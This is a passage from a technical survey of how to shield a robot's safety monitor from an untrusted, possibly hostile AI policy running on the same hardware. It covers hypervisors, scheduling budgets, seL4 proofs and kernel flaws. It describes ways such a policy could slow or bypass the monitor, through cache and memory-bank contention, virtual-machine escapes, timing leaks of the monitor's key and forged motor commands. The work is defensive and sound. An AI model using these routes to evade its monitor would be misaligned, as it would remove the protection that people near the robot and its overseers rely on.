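The main argument for a microkernel is that its partitions share little. Running Linux in a virtual machine takes up to 40,000 lines of supporting code in the version that Martins and Pinto examined. In seL4, each virtual machine has its own copy of this code outside the kernel, so an attacker who breaks out of Linux into that code is still confined to the policy's partition. Developers have also proved some configurations of the kernel correct. The extra layer slows communication. Signals between virtual machines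 took about 18 microseconds, compared with 1.5 for Jailhouse, though 18 microseconds is under 2% of a one-millisecond control cycle.

A static partitioning hypervisor gives every partition its own processor cores, memory and devices when the machine starts. It has no scheduler, so a hostile policy cannot manipulate scheduling. Its small size also makes it easier to review, but a flaw in it could expose every partition.

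Another weakness of Jailhouse is that it starts from a Linux system that remains privileged and helps manage the other partitions. Martins and Pinto argue that this system is part of every partition's trusted computing base. Jiao runs on Jailhouse and places user applications in that Linux system, so a policy running there could attack the safety partition from a privileged position. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jailhouse has had no code changes since January 2023. Bao, which needs no privileged Linux system, had a new release in March 2026.

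ARINC 653 is a standard for aircraft computers that gives each partition a fixed area of memory and fixed slots in a repeating timetable. The policy cannot change the timetable, and a reviewer can see in advance exactly when the monitor will run. Heiser, who works on a competing approach, objects that each slot has to be long enough for the slowest possible case, and other partitions cannot use leftover time. Partitions may also respond slowly to events. In his example, a control loop runs every 5 milliseconds, and a network message may have to wait that long. The delay matters less for a monitor that reads its sensors at fixed intervals.

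These designs can overlap. The Xen hypervisor can run an ARINC 653 timetable, and seL4 can switch between groups of partitions on a fixed schedule.

### One chip or two

A separate safety processor follows Rushby's original model of physically separate machines connected by real wires. *A Distributed Secure System* (Rushby and Randell, 1983) proposed a system of this kind that linked standard Unix machines through small trusted mechanisms.

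Putting the monitor on a separate safety processor suits a robot because the monitor then shares no memory, caches or kernel with the policy's computer. The main chip's page tables, IOMMU and hypervisor are therefore outside the trusted computing base. An attacker who controls the entire main chip, including its boot code, can reach the safety processor only through the connections between them. A reviewer can find those connections on a circuit diagram, which is much easier than analysing a hypervisor. The monitor must still parse messages safely, and the motor drives must accept commands only from the monitor.

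The objections to separate hardware are mostly practical. Yen and colleagues report that robot makers have traditionally put motor control on microcontrollers and perception on separate Linux computers. They argue that this separation scales badly because extra sensors and accelerators add cost, wiring and points of failure. Heiser cites the limits on space, weight and power that Nesti and colleagues raised. These arguments are strongest for machines with many critical functions. A robot that needs only one monitor can add a single microcontroller, which costs and weighs little compared with the computer running the policy.

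Bandwidth matters only for some monitors. Sending the 1,404-byte table of commands twice a second takes about 22 kilobits per second, which even a 1-megabit CAN bus, a common link in vehicles and robots, can carry. A 1280-by-720 depth camera that sends two bytes per pixel at 30 frames per second produces about 440 megabits per second. If the policy and the monitor both need those images, a shared chip has a clear advantage. Martins and Pinto measured transfers of about 1,300 to 1,500 megabytes per second through shared memory, enough for more than 20 such cameras.

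The case for a second chip therefore depends on how much sensor data the monitor has to process. A microcontroller can check joint speeds and a laser scanner's distance readings. A filter that maps the whole workspace from depth cameras, like VLPSA's, needs far more computing power. The second chip might then need an accelerator, large drivers and a full operating system, all of which would add to the trusted computing base.

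## Keeping the monitor on time on a shared chip

A monitor that reaches the right decision too late does not protect anyone. The separation kernel can keep a hostile policy out of the monitor's memory, but the policy can still try to slow the monitor by competing for shared processor time, caches and memory bandwidth.

### The delay budget

The earlier protective-distance example allowed 0.1 seconds between a person coming too close and the robot starting to brake. The table divides this time into steps, using illustrative figures for a monitor that runs every 5 milliseconds. The last column shows how much the gap shrinks during each step if the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s.

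| Step | Longest time | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects the person over two sweeps | 80 ms | 20.8 cm |
| The scanner's message reaches the monitor | 2 ms | 0.5 cm |
| The data wait for the monitor's next cycle | 5 ms | 1.3 cm |
| The monitor checks the policy's command | 2 ms | 0.5 cm |
| The corrected command reaches the motor drives | 2 ms | 0.5 cm |
| The drives build up braking torque | 5 ms | 1.3 cm |
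| Spare time | 4 ms | 1.0 cm |

Each extra millisecond therefore adds 2.6 millimetres. For the mobile robot in the braking example, which is moving at 1.62 m/s and accelerates throughout the delay, it adds 3.6 millimetres. Half of that is travel during the delay, and half is because braking starts from a higher speed.

The scanner and the drives have their own processors, so the policy cannot slow them by overloading the main chip. The steps between them normally take about a tenth of the total time, but a hostile policy may be able to make them take longer.

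### Processor-time budgets

The simplest schedulers always run the ready task with the highest priority. Engineers usually give high priority to urgent tasks, which are not always the critical ones. In an example from Heiser, a critical control loop needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100 milliseconds. A network driver on the same core is less critical but needs to run far more often. If the control loop has top priority, the driver may wait 20 milliseconds and lose packets. But giving the driver top priority means that a bug or an attacker can keep it running forever, so the control loop never runs.

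A time budget solves this. The driver gets top priority but may use only 2 microseconds in every 10, so it responds quickly but can never take more than 20% of the core. The control loop gets at least the other 80% and finishes its 20 milliseconds of work in about 25. Trustworthy Systems' *Mixed-Criticality Real-time Systems* gives a more extreme example where the driver may use 2 microseconds in every 3. A control loop that needs 25 milliseconds then takes about 75, still within its 100-millisecond deadline. Both results hold whatever the driver does with its time.

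seL4 keeps each time budget in a kernel object called a scheduling context, and a thread without one cannot run. Capabilities protect these objects, so a policy cannot give itself more time, although seL4's developers have not finished verifying this mechanism. A program can lend its scheduling context to a service it calls, so the service uses the caller's budget. Otherwise, a hostile policy could use up the time of a service the monitor also needs.

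Criticality-aware scheduling also sets in advance which tasks lose time when there isn't enough for all of them. In the approach that grew out of Vestal's 2007 paper, a critical task has two estimates of its running time. Suppose the monitor has never taken more than 2 milliseconds in tests, but engineers can only prove that it takes at most 4. A logging task on the same core needs 2.5 milliseconds of each 5-millisecond cycle, so both tasks fit if the monitor takes 2 milliseconds but not if it takes 4. The scheduler therefore runs both and suspends the logging task whenever the monitor exceeds 2 milliseconds.

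De Niz, Andersson and colleagues observe in *Mixed-Trust Scheduling* that most of this research ignores security and assumes that the operating system works. They designed a scheme for cases where it does not.

### Scheduling trusted and untrusted code together

De Niz and colleagues split each task into two parts. The ordinary part runs in a guest operating system, such as Linux, under a conventional scheduler that can interrupt one task to run another. The trusted part runs inside a verified hypervisor and produces a safe default action, such as making a drone hover, if the ordinary part doesn't finish in time. The hypervisor has its own, simpler scheduler, which never interrupts a trusted part once it has started. Ordinary parts run only when no trusted part is waiting.

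The test of whether all the tasks can meet their deadlines has three steps:

1. For each trusted part, calculate R, the longest time it can take to finish after the hypervisor activates it, including any wait for other trusted parts.
2. Set a timer in the hypervisor to E = D − R, where D is the task's deadline. Both are measured from the start of the task.
3. Check that the ordinary part always finishes before E, even after every possible interruption.

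Suppose one core runs an arm task every 20 milliseconds and a gripper task every 50, and each must finish before its next run is due. The arm task has priority. Its ordinary part takes up to 6 milliseconds and its trusted part up to 1. For the gripper task, these limits are 10 and 2 milliseconds.

The arm's trusted part may have to wait 2 milliseconds for the gripper's, so its R is 3 and its timer expires after 17 milliseconds. The gripper's trusted part may have to wait 1 millisecond for the arm's, so its R is also 3 and its timer expires after 47 milliseconds.

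The arm's ordinary part finishes within 8 milliseconds, because only the gripper's 2-millisecond trusted part can delay it. The gripper's ordinary part may have to wait for both parts of the arm task, so it can take 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 milliseconds. Both finish before their timers expire, and the set of tasks passes the test.

If an attacker hangs Linux, the arm's timer expires after 17 milliseconds, and the trusted part brakes the arm by the 20-millisecond deadline. The attacker cannot change this result, because the first two steps depend only on deadlines and the running times of trusted code. The third step determines whether the robot can do useful work when Linux is running normally.

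The timer catches late commands but not harmful ones that arrive on time. A designer can deal with those by putting the monitor in the trusted part and running it in every cycle. The test already allows for this because it assumes that every trusted part always runs.

De Niz and colleagues implemented the scheme on a Raspberry Pi 3, but their mathematical model covers only one core. If other cores are active, software running on them can lengthen the 1- and 2-millisecond times that the calculation treats as fixed.

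### How cores slow each other down

Running the monitor on its own core protects it from competition for processor time, but most chips still share other resources between cores. If the policy fills a shared cache, it pushes out the monitor's data, which the monitor then has to fetch again from the much slower main memory. Requests from both then queue on the same buses and at the same memory controller. Heat from the policy's work can also slow the monitor, because many small computers lower their clock speeds as they warm up.

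Accelerators have similar problems. *PairSight* (2026) reports that partitioning a graphics processor separates its computing units but leaves the second-level cache, memory channels and interconnect shared. When one neural network's operations ran alongside another's, the slowdown ranged from negligible to more than twofold. The monitor's person detector could therefore miss its deadlines even with its own partition of the policy's graphics processor.

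In *Ripple* (2026), Zhang and Ma tested an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small computer whose main and graphics processors share one memory. They ran four typical robot and AI-agent tasks on the main processor, including obstacle mapping and estimating distances from a pair of cameras, while a language model ran on the graphics processor. The robot tasks slowed down, but they didn't on a server with separate graphics memory. A graphics processor can have thousands of memory requests in progress at once, which crowd out the few from the main processor. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has the same memory bandwidth and shares it in the same way.

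The table compares these results with three other studies. In *H-MBR*, Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025) ran image-processing and other automotive benchmarks while three neighbouring cores wrote to memory continuously. The remaining rows show interference designed to cause as much slowdown as possible. It targeted the shared cache in *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Manley and colleagues, 2024) and main memory in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how long the monitor's 2-millisecond check would take under each slowdown.

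| Hardware | Interfering load | Slowdown | Time for a 2 ms check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | Language model on the graphics processor | 1.7 to 2.5 times | 3.4 to 5 ms |
| ZCU104 board, four Arm Cortex-A53 cores | Continuous writing by three cores | Up to 2.3 times | 4.6 ms |
| BeagleV Ahead, four RISC-V cores | Hostile cache traffic | 3.5 times | 7 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4, four Arm Cortex-A72 cores | Hostile cache traffic | 8.7 times | 17 ms |
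| Raspberry Pi 5, four Arm Cortex-A76 cores | Hostile memory traffic | 88 times | 176 ms |

The 4 milliseconds of spare time in the delay budget would cover the first two slowdowns but none of the others. The largest would add about 45 centimetres to the distance the robot and the person cover before braking starts. In the arm-and-gripper example, the Raspberry Pi 4's slowdown would raise the arm's R from 3 milliseconds to 26, past its 20-millisecond deadline, so no timer setting would work. These figures are pessimistic for a small monitor, because the test programs used the cache or memory heavily. A monitor that works mostly from its core's private cache should slow down less.

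### Dividing the cache and rationing memory

Cache partitioning stops one program from pushing another's data out of the shared cache. A hypervisor can do this in software by giving each program memory pages that map to different parts of the cache, a technique called cache colouring. Some newer Arm chips can divide the cache in hardware, into as many as four parts. On NVIDIA's Orin, where each group of four cores shares a 2-megabyte cache, the smallest part is 512 kilobytes. If the monitor gets that part, the other cores in the group lose a quarter of their cache.

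*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano et al., 2025) tested this hardware on Orin and two Rockchip processors. The hardware was effective, but the degree of protection depended on the type and intensity of the interfering load. For example, large writes can bypass the shared cache and go straight to memory, where cache partitioning has no effect.

The hostile cache traffic in the table also worked despite partitioning. A cache has several banks that handle requests in parallel, but requests to the same bank have to queue, even if they are for data in different partitions. Sullivan and colleagues cite an earlier software defence that limited each core's access to the cache. It kept the protected task within 10% of its normal running time but made the restricted tasks up to 300 times slower.

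Bandwidth reservation limits how often each partition can use main memory. In H-MBR, which Oliveira and colleagues built into the Bao hypervisor, counters in each core track its memory accesses. If a core uses up its budget, the hypervisor idles it until the next period. With 50 accesses allowed per 10 microseconds, the protected programs ran at nearly normal speed. Raising the budget to 100 slowed the most sensitive program by a factor of 1.45. Apart from the time spent idle, the mechanism itself reduced the restricted partition's performance by 14% with a period of 1 microsecond, 2% with 2 microseconds and less than 1% with 10.

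H-MBR counts memory accesses by processor cores but not by graphics processors, and the graphics processor causes the problem on the DGX Spark. Zhang and Ma found that the DGX Spark has no usable bandwidth counters and that its firmware does not enable Arm's standard controls for dividing memory bandwidth. Reducing the number of the graphics processor's computing units that the language model used from 48 to 8 barely helped.

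Their scheduler, Ripple, instead uses the fact that each layer of a neural network reads a known amount of data. It lets the graphics processor run a few layers at a time and pauses it if more work would make another task late. Ripple kept missed deadlines to its target of 2%, which would still mean up to four late decisions every second for a monitor that runs 200 times a second. Ripple also relies on changes to the software that runs the neural network. In a robot, that software would be in the policy's partition, where an attacker could remove the changes.

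A stricter method is to stop other software while critical code runs. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) describes a system that identifies the code most exposed to contention and freezes competing tasks when necessary. The system uses a Linux feature to freeze tasks, so if the policy were hostile, the hypervisor would have to do the freezing instead. Freezing the policy for 2 milliseconds in every 5 would reduce its running time by 40%. The hypervisor would also need a reliable way to pause the graphics processor.

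### What timing analysis can prove

The aim of worst-case execution time analysis is to find an upper limit on running time that holds for every input and hardware state. Both the monitor and the kernel need such a limit, because if the policy makes a system call just before the monitor is due to run, the monitor may have to wait until the kernel reaches a point where it can switch.

According to Heiser, seL4 is the only kernel with memory protection known to have a sound and complete analysis of this kind. Researchers first did the analysis for Armv6 processors, which are now mostly obsolete. They could not keep it up to date because Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes, so a robot with a current Arm chip has no equivalent limit for its kernel. They recently repeated the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores. The seL4 proofs cover only one active core, so they do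 not bound interference from other cores.

*Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) includes the effects of a cache shared between cores when calculating worst-case running time. Its examples are small programs such as a binary search and an insertion sort. A worst-case limit for a whole commercial chip would also have to cover the memory controller and interconnect, whose internal workings are often secret. Engineers therefore rely largely on measurements plus a safety margin, which cannot rule out a slower, untested case.

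### What aviation authorities require

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, and its US counterpart, the FAA, have published nearly identical guidance on this problem: EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), which is also called AC 20-193. Both describe one acceptable way to meet the airworthiness rules and allow others. For software at the two most demanding assurance levels, the applicant has to do four main things about interference:

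1. Identify every channel through which programs on different cores could interfere with each other, and verify that the chosen countermeasures work.
2. Show that the total demand for memory, interconnect and other shared resources never exceeds what the chip can supply, even in the worst case.
3. Show that every program works correctly and has enough time when all the software runs together in its final configuration.
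4. Detect and contain failures within the chip, if necessary with a "safety net" outside it.

Robust partitioning means that no partition exceeds its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. An applicant who has verified this may measure each program's worst-case execution time separately. Without robust partitioning or another proven countermeasure, the applicant has to analyse the execution time and confirm it by testing with everything running.

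EASA and the FAA exempt cores that do not share memory or cache, including some graphics processors. A graphics processor like the DGX Spark's should not qualify, because it shares main memory.

These requirements make it hard to overlook interference from known software. But a test in the final configuration runs the programs the applicant intends to install, and an attacker who takes over a partition can replace those programs.

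### When the contention is deliberate

A hostile partition can create far worse contention than an ordinary stress test. Of the loads Sullivan and colleagues tried on the Raspberry Pi 5 in 2026, the one that caused the 88-fold slowdown used the least memory bandwidth, and the one that used the most caused the smallest slowdown. An engineer who tested the monitor by saturating the memory would have missed the worst case.

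Main memory is fast because its many banks work in parallel. In the worst case, all requests queue at one bank and the memory delivers only about 1 gigabyte per second, which is about 0.5% of the advertised peak on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin. That rate has hardly changed over several generations of memory because it depends on the electrical properties of the memory cells. Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues (*SBA*, 2026) slowed neighbouring programs more than a thousandfold on Intel and AMD processors. Intel's bandwidth control failed to prevent this, and AMD's worked only with very low limits.

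A bandwidth limit low enough to stop such traffic leaves the policy little bandwidth. On a simulated four-core RISC-V chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit the untrusted cores to 53 megabytes per second to keep the protected program within about 10% of its normal running time. At that rate, reading a typical robot policy's 6 gigabytes of parameters once would take nearly two minutes.

They therefore designed a regulator that applies the limit to each bank separately. It gave ordinary programs 5.74 times the performance on average, with similar protection, and added less than 0.5% to the chip's area. But it needs new hardware, and so far it exists only as an open-source design tested in simulation.

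On today's chips, a designer can reduce the policy's ability to delay the monitor by keeping the monitor's code and data in memory that the policy cannot use. On a robot arm, the timer circuit mentioned earlier can also stop the motors if the monitor's commands arrive late. Each command should carry the time of the sensor reading it is based on, because a delayed monitor could otherwise send commands on time but base them on old data. With these measures, a hostile policy can still force the arm to stop repeatedly, but it cannot keep the arm moving by delaying the monitor.

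A walking robot cannot fall back on such a timer, so the surest way to keep its monitor and balance controller on time is to run them on a processor with its own memory.

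## The evidence that separation kernels isolate

A single bug in the separation kernel could let the policy change the monitor's limits, and testing cannot rule out such a bug. The strongest evidence comes from seL4, whose developers have proved mathematically that the kernel's code enforces isolation. In 2026 they fixed flaws that those proofs did not cover.

### What the proofs establish

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes the central proof as one of functional correctness. seL4's developers wrote a specification of what the kernel may do in response to every request a program can make, and proved that the C code never does anything else. Any safety property that holds for the specification therefore also holds for the code. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the whole argument. The proof rules out entire classes of bugs in the verified code, such as buffer overflows and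 null pointer errors.

The processor runs machine code, and a compiler can make mistakes when it translates C into machine code. A second proof, of binary correctness, shows that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for one compiler mistake, in which GCC 14.2 mistranslated a system call on RISC-V processors. The binary proof covers only the kernel, so it would not catch a similar mistake in the monitor.

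Three security properties build on functional correctness:

- Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability means that it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources. This doesn't include a guarantee that the other program meets its deadlines.
- Confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.

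Suppose the policy again tries to raise the monitor's stored speed limit from 0.25 to 2.5 m/s. It can make any system calls, in any order and with any arguments. If the designer has set up the partitions so that the policy neither has nor can acquire authority over that memory, the integrity proof shows that none of those calls changes the limit. This is close to Rushby's requirement that M(y) = M(x), but it is proved for actual C code. The proof does not restrict what the policy writes into the command channel, because the policy is authorised to write there.

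The setup therefore needs its own evidence. In some configurations, a developer can list each partition's capabilities in the language capDL, and a verified program then sets up the system to match the list at startup. This prevents errors in applying the list, but the developer can still make mistakes when writing it.

### Effort and coverage

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported on the first proof, which covered about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 11 person-years, and the team spent about nine more on reusable tools and methods. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and the proof uncovered another 144.

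At that rate of about 800 lines per person-year, verifying a 1,000-line monitor would take one person about 15 months, and verifying Linux, with tens of millions of lines, would take tens of thousands of years. These estimates are rough because proof tools have improved since 2009 and a monitor's proof also has to cover the physics of the robot. Still, the difference is large enough that designers try to verify the kernel and the monitor but leave Linux unverified in the policy's partition.

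The verified part of seL4 now has about 10,000 lines of code. Each proof covers only particular configurations of processor type and kernel features. For example, the first correctness proof for 64-bit RISC-V left out floating-point support and the "fast path", a shortcut for common messages between programs, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 12.0.0 Release* (2020).

The table shows which properties have proofs on each type of processor. A dash means that the developers have not announced one.

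| Processor and version | Functional correctness | Binary correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes, 2024 | – | Yes, 2025 | Yes, 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | Yes, 2026 | – | – | – |

The results for 64-bit Arm matter most for current robots, because many robot computers use 64-bit Arm processors. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, announced the confidentiality proof in August 2026 and has started the proof of system initialisation for these processors. Until someone completes a binary proof, users of 64-bit Arm have to trust the compiler.

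### What a robot needs from the kernel

Integrity and timeliness matter most for limiting physical harm. Secrecy matters less, since the monitor's guarantee does not depend on hiding its source code. However, the cryptographic key that authenticates commands to the motor drives does need to be secret, because a policy that learns the key and can reach the motor network can forge commands that the drives will accept.

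The proof of timeliness is weaker. seL4's time budgets are part of its mixed-criticality version. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for that version on RISC-V in June 2026 and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm. The proof work uncovered a number of the problems that version 16.0.0 fixed. But functional correctness only means that the budgets work as specified, and it doesn't limit how long a kernel operation can take.

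A designer using 64-bit Arm can instead use seL4's domain scheduler, which runs groups of programs according to a timetable. In a 5-millisecond cycle, the timetable might give the monitor 2 milliseconds and the policy 3. Until 2026, the security proofs covered only kernels with one fixed timetable built in. Version 15.0.0 lets a system load different timetables, and Proofcraft has verified the change. The robot can therefore give Linux long time slots during startup, then switch to the 5-millisecond cycle before its motors receive power. The policy's partition must not have the capability to change the timetable.

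All these proofs apply to a kernel running on a single core. seL4 has a multicore version, but nobody has proved it correct, and it does not support the domain scheduler. A designer who wants the proofs to apply therefore has to run the monitor, Linux and the policy's other main-processor work on one core of a chip that may have a dozen.

Proofcraft is extending the proofs to systems where each core runs its own copy of seL4. An application could then use several cores, while each copy of the kernel would remain close to the single-core version that the team has already verified. These proofs would not cover contention between the cores for caches and memory. For now, no configuration combines proofs of integrity, time budgets and multicore operation.

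### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation lists the conditions under which its proofs hold. One of them, concerning devices with direct memory access, came up in the discussion of IOMMUs. The main others are:

- The kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct. It mostly handles entering and leaving the kernel and direct access to hardware.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel correctly and leaves it in a valid starting state.
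- The operations that manage the caches and stored address translations work properly and do not affect the kernel's behaviour.
- The hardware works as the proof's model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The developers identified all the conditions needed for the kernel's own access to virtual memory. Isabelle/HOL checks the conditions they stated but cannot tell whether they missed one.
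- For confidentiality, the model includes every route by which information could leak. The foundation acknowledges that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

About 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code are unverified, compared with 10,000 verified lines. A hostile policy can attack the unverified code if errors are easier to find there.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since the first proof in 2009. This is a strong record for a kernel in long-term use, but it excludes unverified code that the proofs assume is correct. Developers have found small defects in every class of that code, even in verified configurations, including boot code and code that depends on assumptions about the hardware or compiler.

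### The flaws of 2024 to 2026

The table compares seL4 configurations with and without proofs, using the release notes for version 16.0.0 and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024).

| Fixed in | Class of flaw | Where | Verified configurations affected? | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Null pointer | Multicore Arm with virtualisation | No | Kernel crash |
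| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Incorrect bookkeeping | x86 with virtualisation | No | Kernel crash |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Missing check in cache maintenance | 32-bit Arm without virtualisation | Yes | Kernel crash |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Escape from a virtual machine | 64-bit x86 with virtualisation | No | Attacker's code runs in the kernel |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Register leak when switching tasks | Arm with virtualisation | Yes | One virtual machine alters a register value in another |

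The cache maintenance flaw was in every earlier version of seL4. The kernel did not check whether memory was still in use before performing a cache operation on it, and the operation could crash the whole system. The proof assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour, so it could not reveal the flaw. Two years earlier, version 13.0.0 had fixed a cache maintenance crash in an unverified Arm configuration.

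Exploiting this flaw required authority to rearrange memory mappings, which Microkit does not give to its components, according to the seL4 Foundation. A robot's policy in a custom system might have had that authority. If it had crashed the kernel, the monitor would have stopped too.

The x86 flaw was more serious because it could give an attacker control of everything on the chip. Exploiting it required control of both a virtual machine and the supporting program that runs it. An attacker who broke out of Linux into that program would have controlled both, and could then have taken over the kernel instead of staying confined to the policy's partition. The flaw affected versions 13.0.0, released in July 2024, to 15.0.0.

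The register leak was a limited breach of integrity, and some of the affected configurations were verified ones. When the kernel switched between virtual machines, it failed to keep separate copies of the PAR_EL1 register, so one machine could overwrite a value that another was about to read. An attack needed precise timing. The leak did not affect ordinary programs running directly on seL4, which is a good reason not to put the monitor in its own virtual machine.

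These flaws were outside what the proofs cover. An attacker could run code in the kernel only in an unverified configuration, and both flaws in verified configurations were in operations that the proofs assumed to be correct. But five flaws are a small sample, and developers may look harder for problems in some configurations than in others.

Later in 2026, seL4's developers released version 17.0.0 after auditing unverified configurations and the unverified parts of verified ones. The audit revealed issues that the work on 16.0.0 had missed, although that work had also concentrated on assumptions and unverified code. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues and recommends that users upgrade.

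Attackers can now search such code with much less effort. Anthropic (2026) used its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and had reported 5,087 findings in 680 projects by November 2026. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidate vulnerabilities they reviewed. As far as Anthropic knew, developers had patched only 629 of the reported findings. A robot maker that relies on a small unverified part of the kernel should therefore expect somebody to examine every line of it, and needs a safe way to update robots already in use.

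### Kernels without such proofs

Most commercial real-time kernels rely on testing and review, and some have passed Common Criteria security evaluations. Their vendors have not published machine-checked proofs covering the whole kernel down to its code. These kernels may still be well written, but buyers have less evidence to judge them by. A short list of known flaws is weak evidence if outsiders cannot read the source code.

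These products have had the kinds of flaws that functional correctness rules out. In 2019, the security company Armis published 11 vulnerabilities in the network software of VxWorks, a widely used real-time operating system from Wind River. Six of them could let an attacker run code remotely. Wind River said the versions it designed for safety certification were unaffected. In 2021, BlackBerry disclosed an integer overflow in the memory allocation code of older QNX products, including an edition sold for safety-critical systems.

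Neither case shows that a separation kernel failed to isolate its partitions, because the flaws were in a network stack and a software library. seL4's proofs do not cover those components either. seL4's advantage is that a network stack runs outside the kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the stack gains only the authority the designer gave it. If the stack shares a partition with the monitor, the proofs do not protect the monitor.

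Software that isolates virtual machines can have memory errors too. Anthropic lists a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, an open-source program that runs virtual machines, that could let a guest reach host memory outside the permitted area. In a robot, a flaw of that kind might let the policy bypass every check in the monitor.

Even a kernel that follows its specification exactly can be insecure if the specification is wrong. In *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-Based Communication*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2016) formally modeled the communication services in the ARINC 653 standard. They tried to prove that information could flow only through the permitted channels and found that the standard itself allowed leaks. They confirmed the leaks in two open-source kernels that followed the standard. These leaks threaten confidentiality more than physical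 safety, but ordinary tests for compliance with the standard would not have revealed them.

### Leaks through timing

A kernel can block every forbidden read and write and still let information pass through timing. Suppose a partition that holds a secret fills part of a shared cache to send a one and leaves the cache alone to send a zero. A second partition then times its own memory accesses. If they are slow, the first partition has pushed the second's data out of the cache, and the second reads the bit as a one.

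In *Timing Covert Channel Analysis of the VxWorks MILS Embedded Hypervisor*, Cotroneo, De Simone and Natella (2021) worked with a laboratory licensed for Common Criteria evaluations to test VxWorks MILS, a commercial separation kernel, for timing covert channels. They showed that a malicious program in one partition could send information to another through timing. Designers can also use their method to test whether a particular configuration prevents the leak.

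The experiments are only partly relevant to a robot. They assume a malicious program on the side that holds the secret, whereas a robot's monitor is not designed to leak secrets to the policy. The monitor could still leak its key by accident, for example if its encryption code reads different parts of memory depending on the key. Leaking one bit per 5-millisecond cycle would reveal a 256-bit key in about 1.3 seconds. Encryption code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the key avoids this particular leak.

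In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general defence and built it into seL4. When a processor core switches between partitions, the kernel clears that core's own caches and other stored state. It divides shared caches by cache colouring, and it gives each partition a separate copy of the kernel's code, because shared code can also leak information through the cache. It also makes every switch take the same length of time, so that the duration reveals nothing about what the previous partition did.

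How well time protection works depends on the hardware. Ge and colleagues tested it on Arm and x86 chips and could not close every channel, because software cannot clear all the relevant state on some processors. Time protection is also meant to prevent leaks, whereas the bandwidth limits discussed earlier are meant to stop one partition from slowing another. Dividing the cache helps with both, but a method that prevents leaks may still let a hostile partition slow the monitor by flooding main memory with requests.

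### Whether proofs mislead

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, question how much assurance proofs give the people who use the finished software. Murray had worked on seL4's confidentiality proof. The paper points out that developers may change software to make it easier to verify, and that a proof may hold only if users accept restrictions on how they deploy it. These changes and restrictions can disadvantage users, and the proof may still not cover the system they run.

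seL4 provides examples of both. Klein and colleagues made 54 changes to the C code to help with the first proof, in addition to fixing the defects they found. The first confidentiality proof required device drivers to keep checking their devices for new data instead of responding to interrupts. That restriction would suit a monitor that reads its sensors at fixed intervals, but it could make other software slower or less efficient.

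A buyer can easily overlook these conditions. A maker could truthfully advertise that its robot uses a formally verified kernel even if the robot runs the unverified multicore version, leaves its IOMMU disabled and includes a large graphics driver in the monitor's partition. The buyer should ask for the exact kernel configuration and for evidence that the robot meets each assumption.

The seL4 Foundation responds to such concerns by arguing that an explicit list of assumptions is an advantage, because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces of code instead of searching many thousands of lines. The list can also shrink, since other research groups have verified assembly code and hardware management, and the seL4 team once verified an earlier version of the kernel's boot code.

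The 2026 flaws support both sides. Cache management was on the list, so a reviewer would have known to check it, but a critical crash still remained in every version until July 2026. The proofs reduced the amount of code that could contain such a flaw, but did not ensure that anyone thoroughly checked the rest.

A correct kernel is also only one part of a robot. In a talk described in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned that a whole system can remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved. For instance, the kernel may keep a monitor's memory intact while the monitor uses a speed limit calculated for the wrong payload.

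At the same meeting, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, argued that security is mainly a matter of economics, and that a system needs to be expensive enough to attack that adversaries go elsewhere. That is a reasonable aim against criminals who can choose among many targets, but a hostile policy already inside a robot can attack only that robot's defences. Testers therefore also need to attack complete machines, as red teams have done with drones running seL4.

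## Systems built this way and what their tests showed

Proofs about a kernel do not show that a whole machine stays within its limits under attack. Several teams have built and tested complete systems, but each test left out part of the problem.

### Neural controllers behind a hypervisor

Nesti and colleagues built the two prototypes closest to the basic architecture and published the final results in 2026. Both prototypes run the policy and the monitor in separate partitions of one chip, under a commercial hypervisor called CLARE.

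One prototype balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The other is a small rover that drives itself along a corridor.

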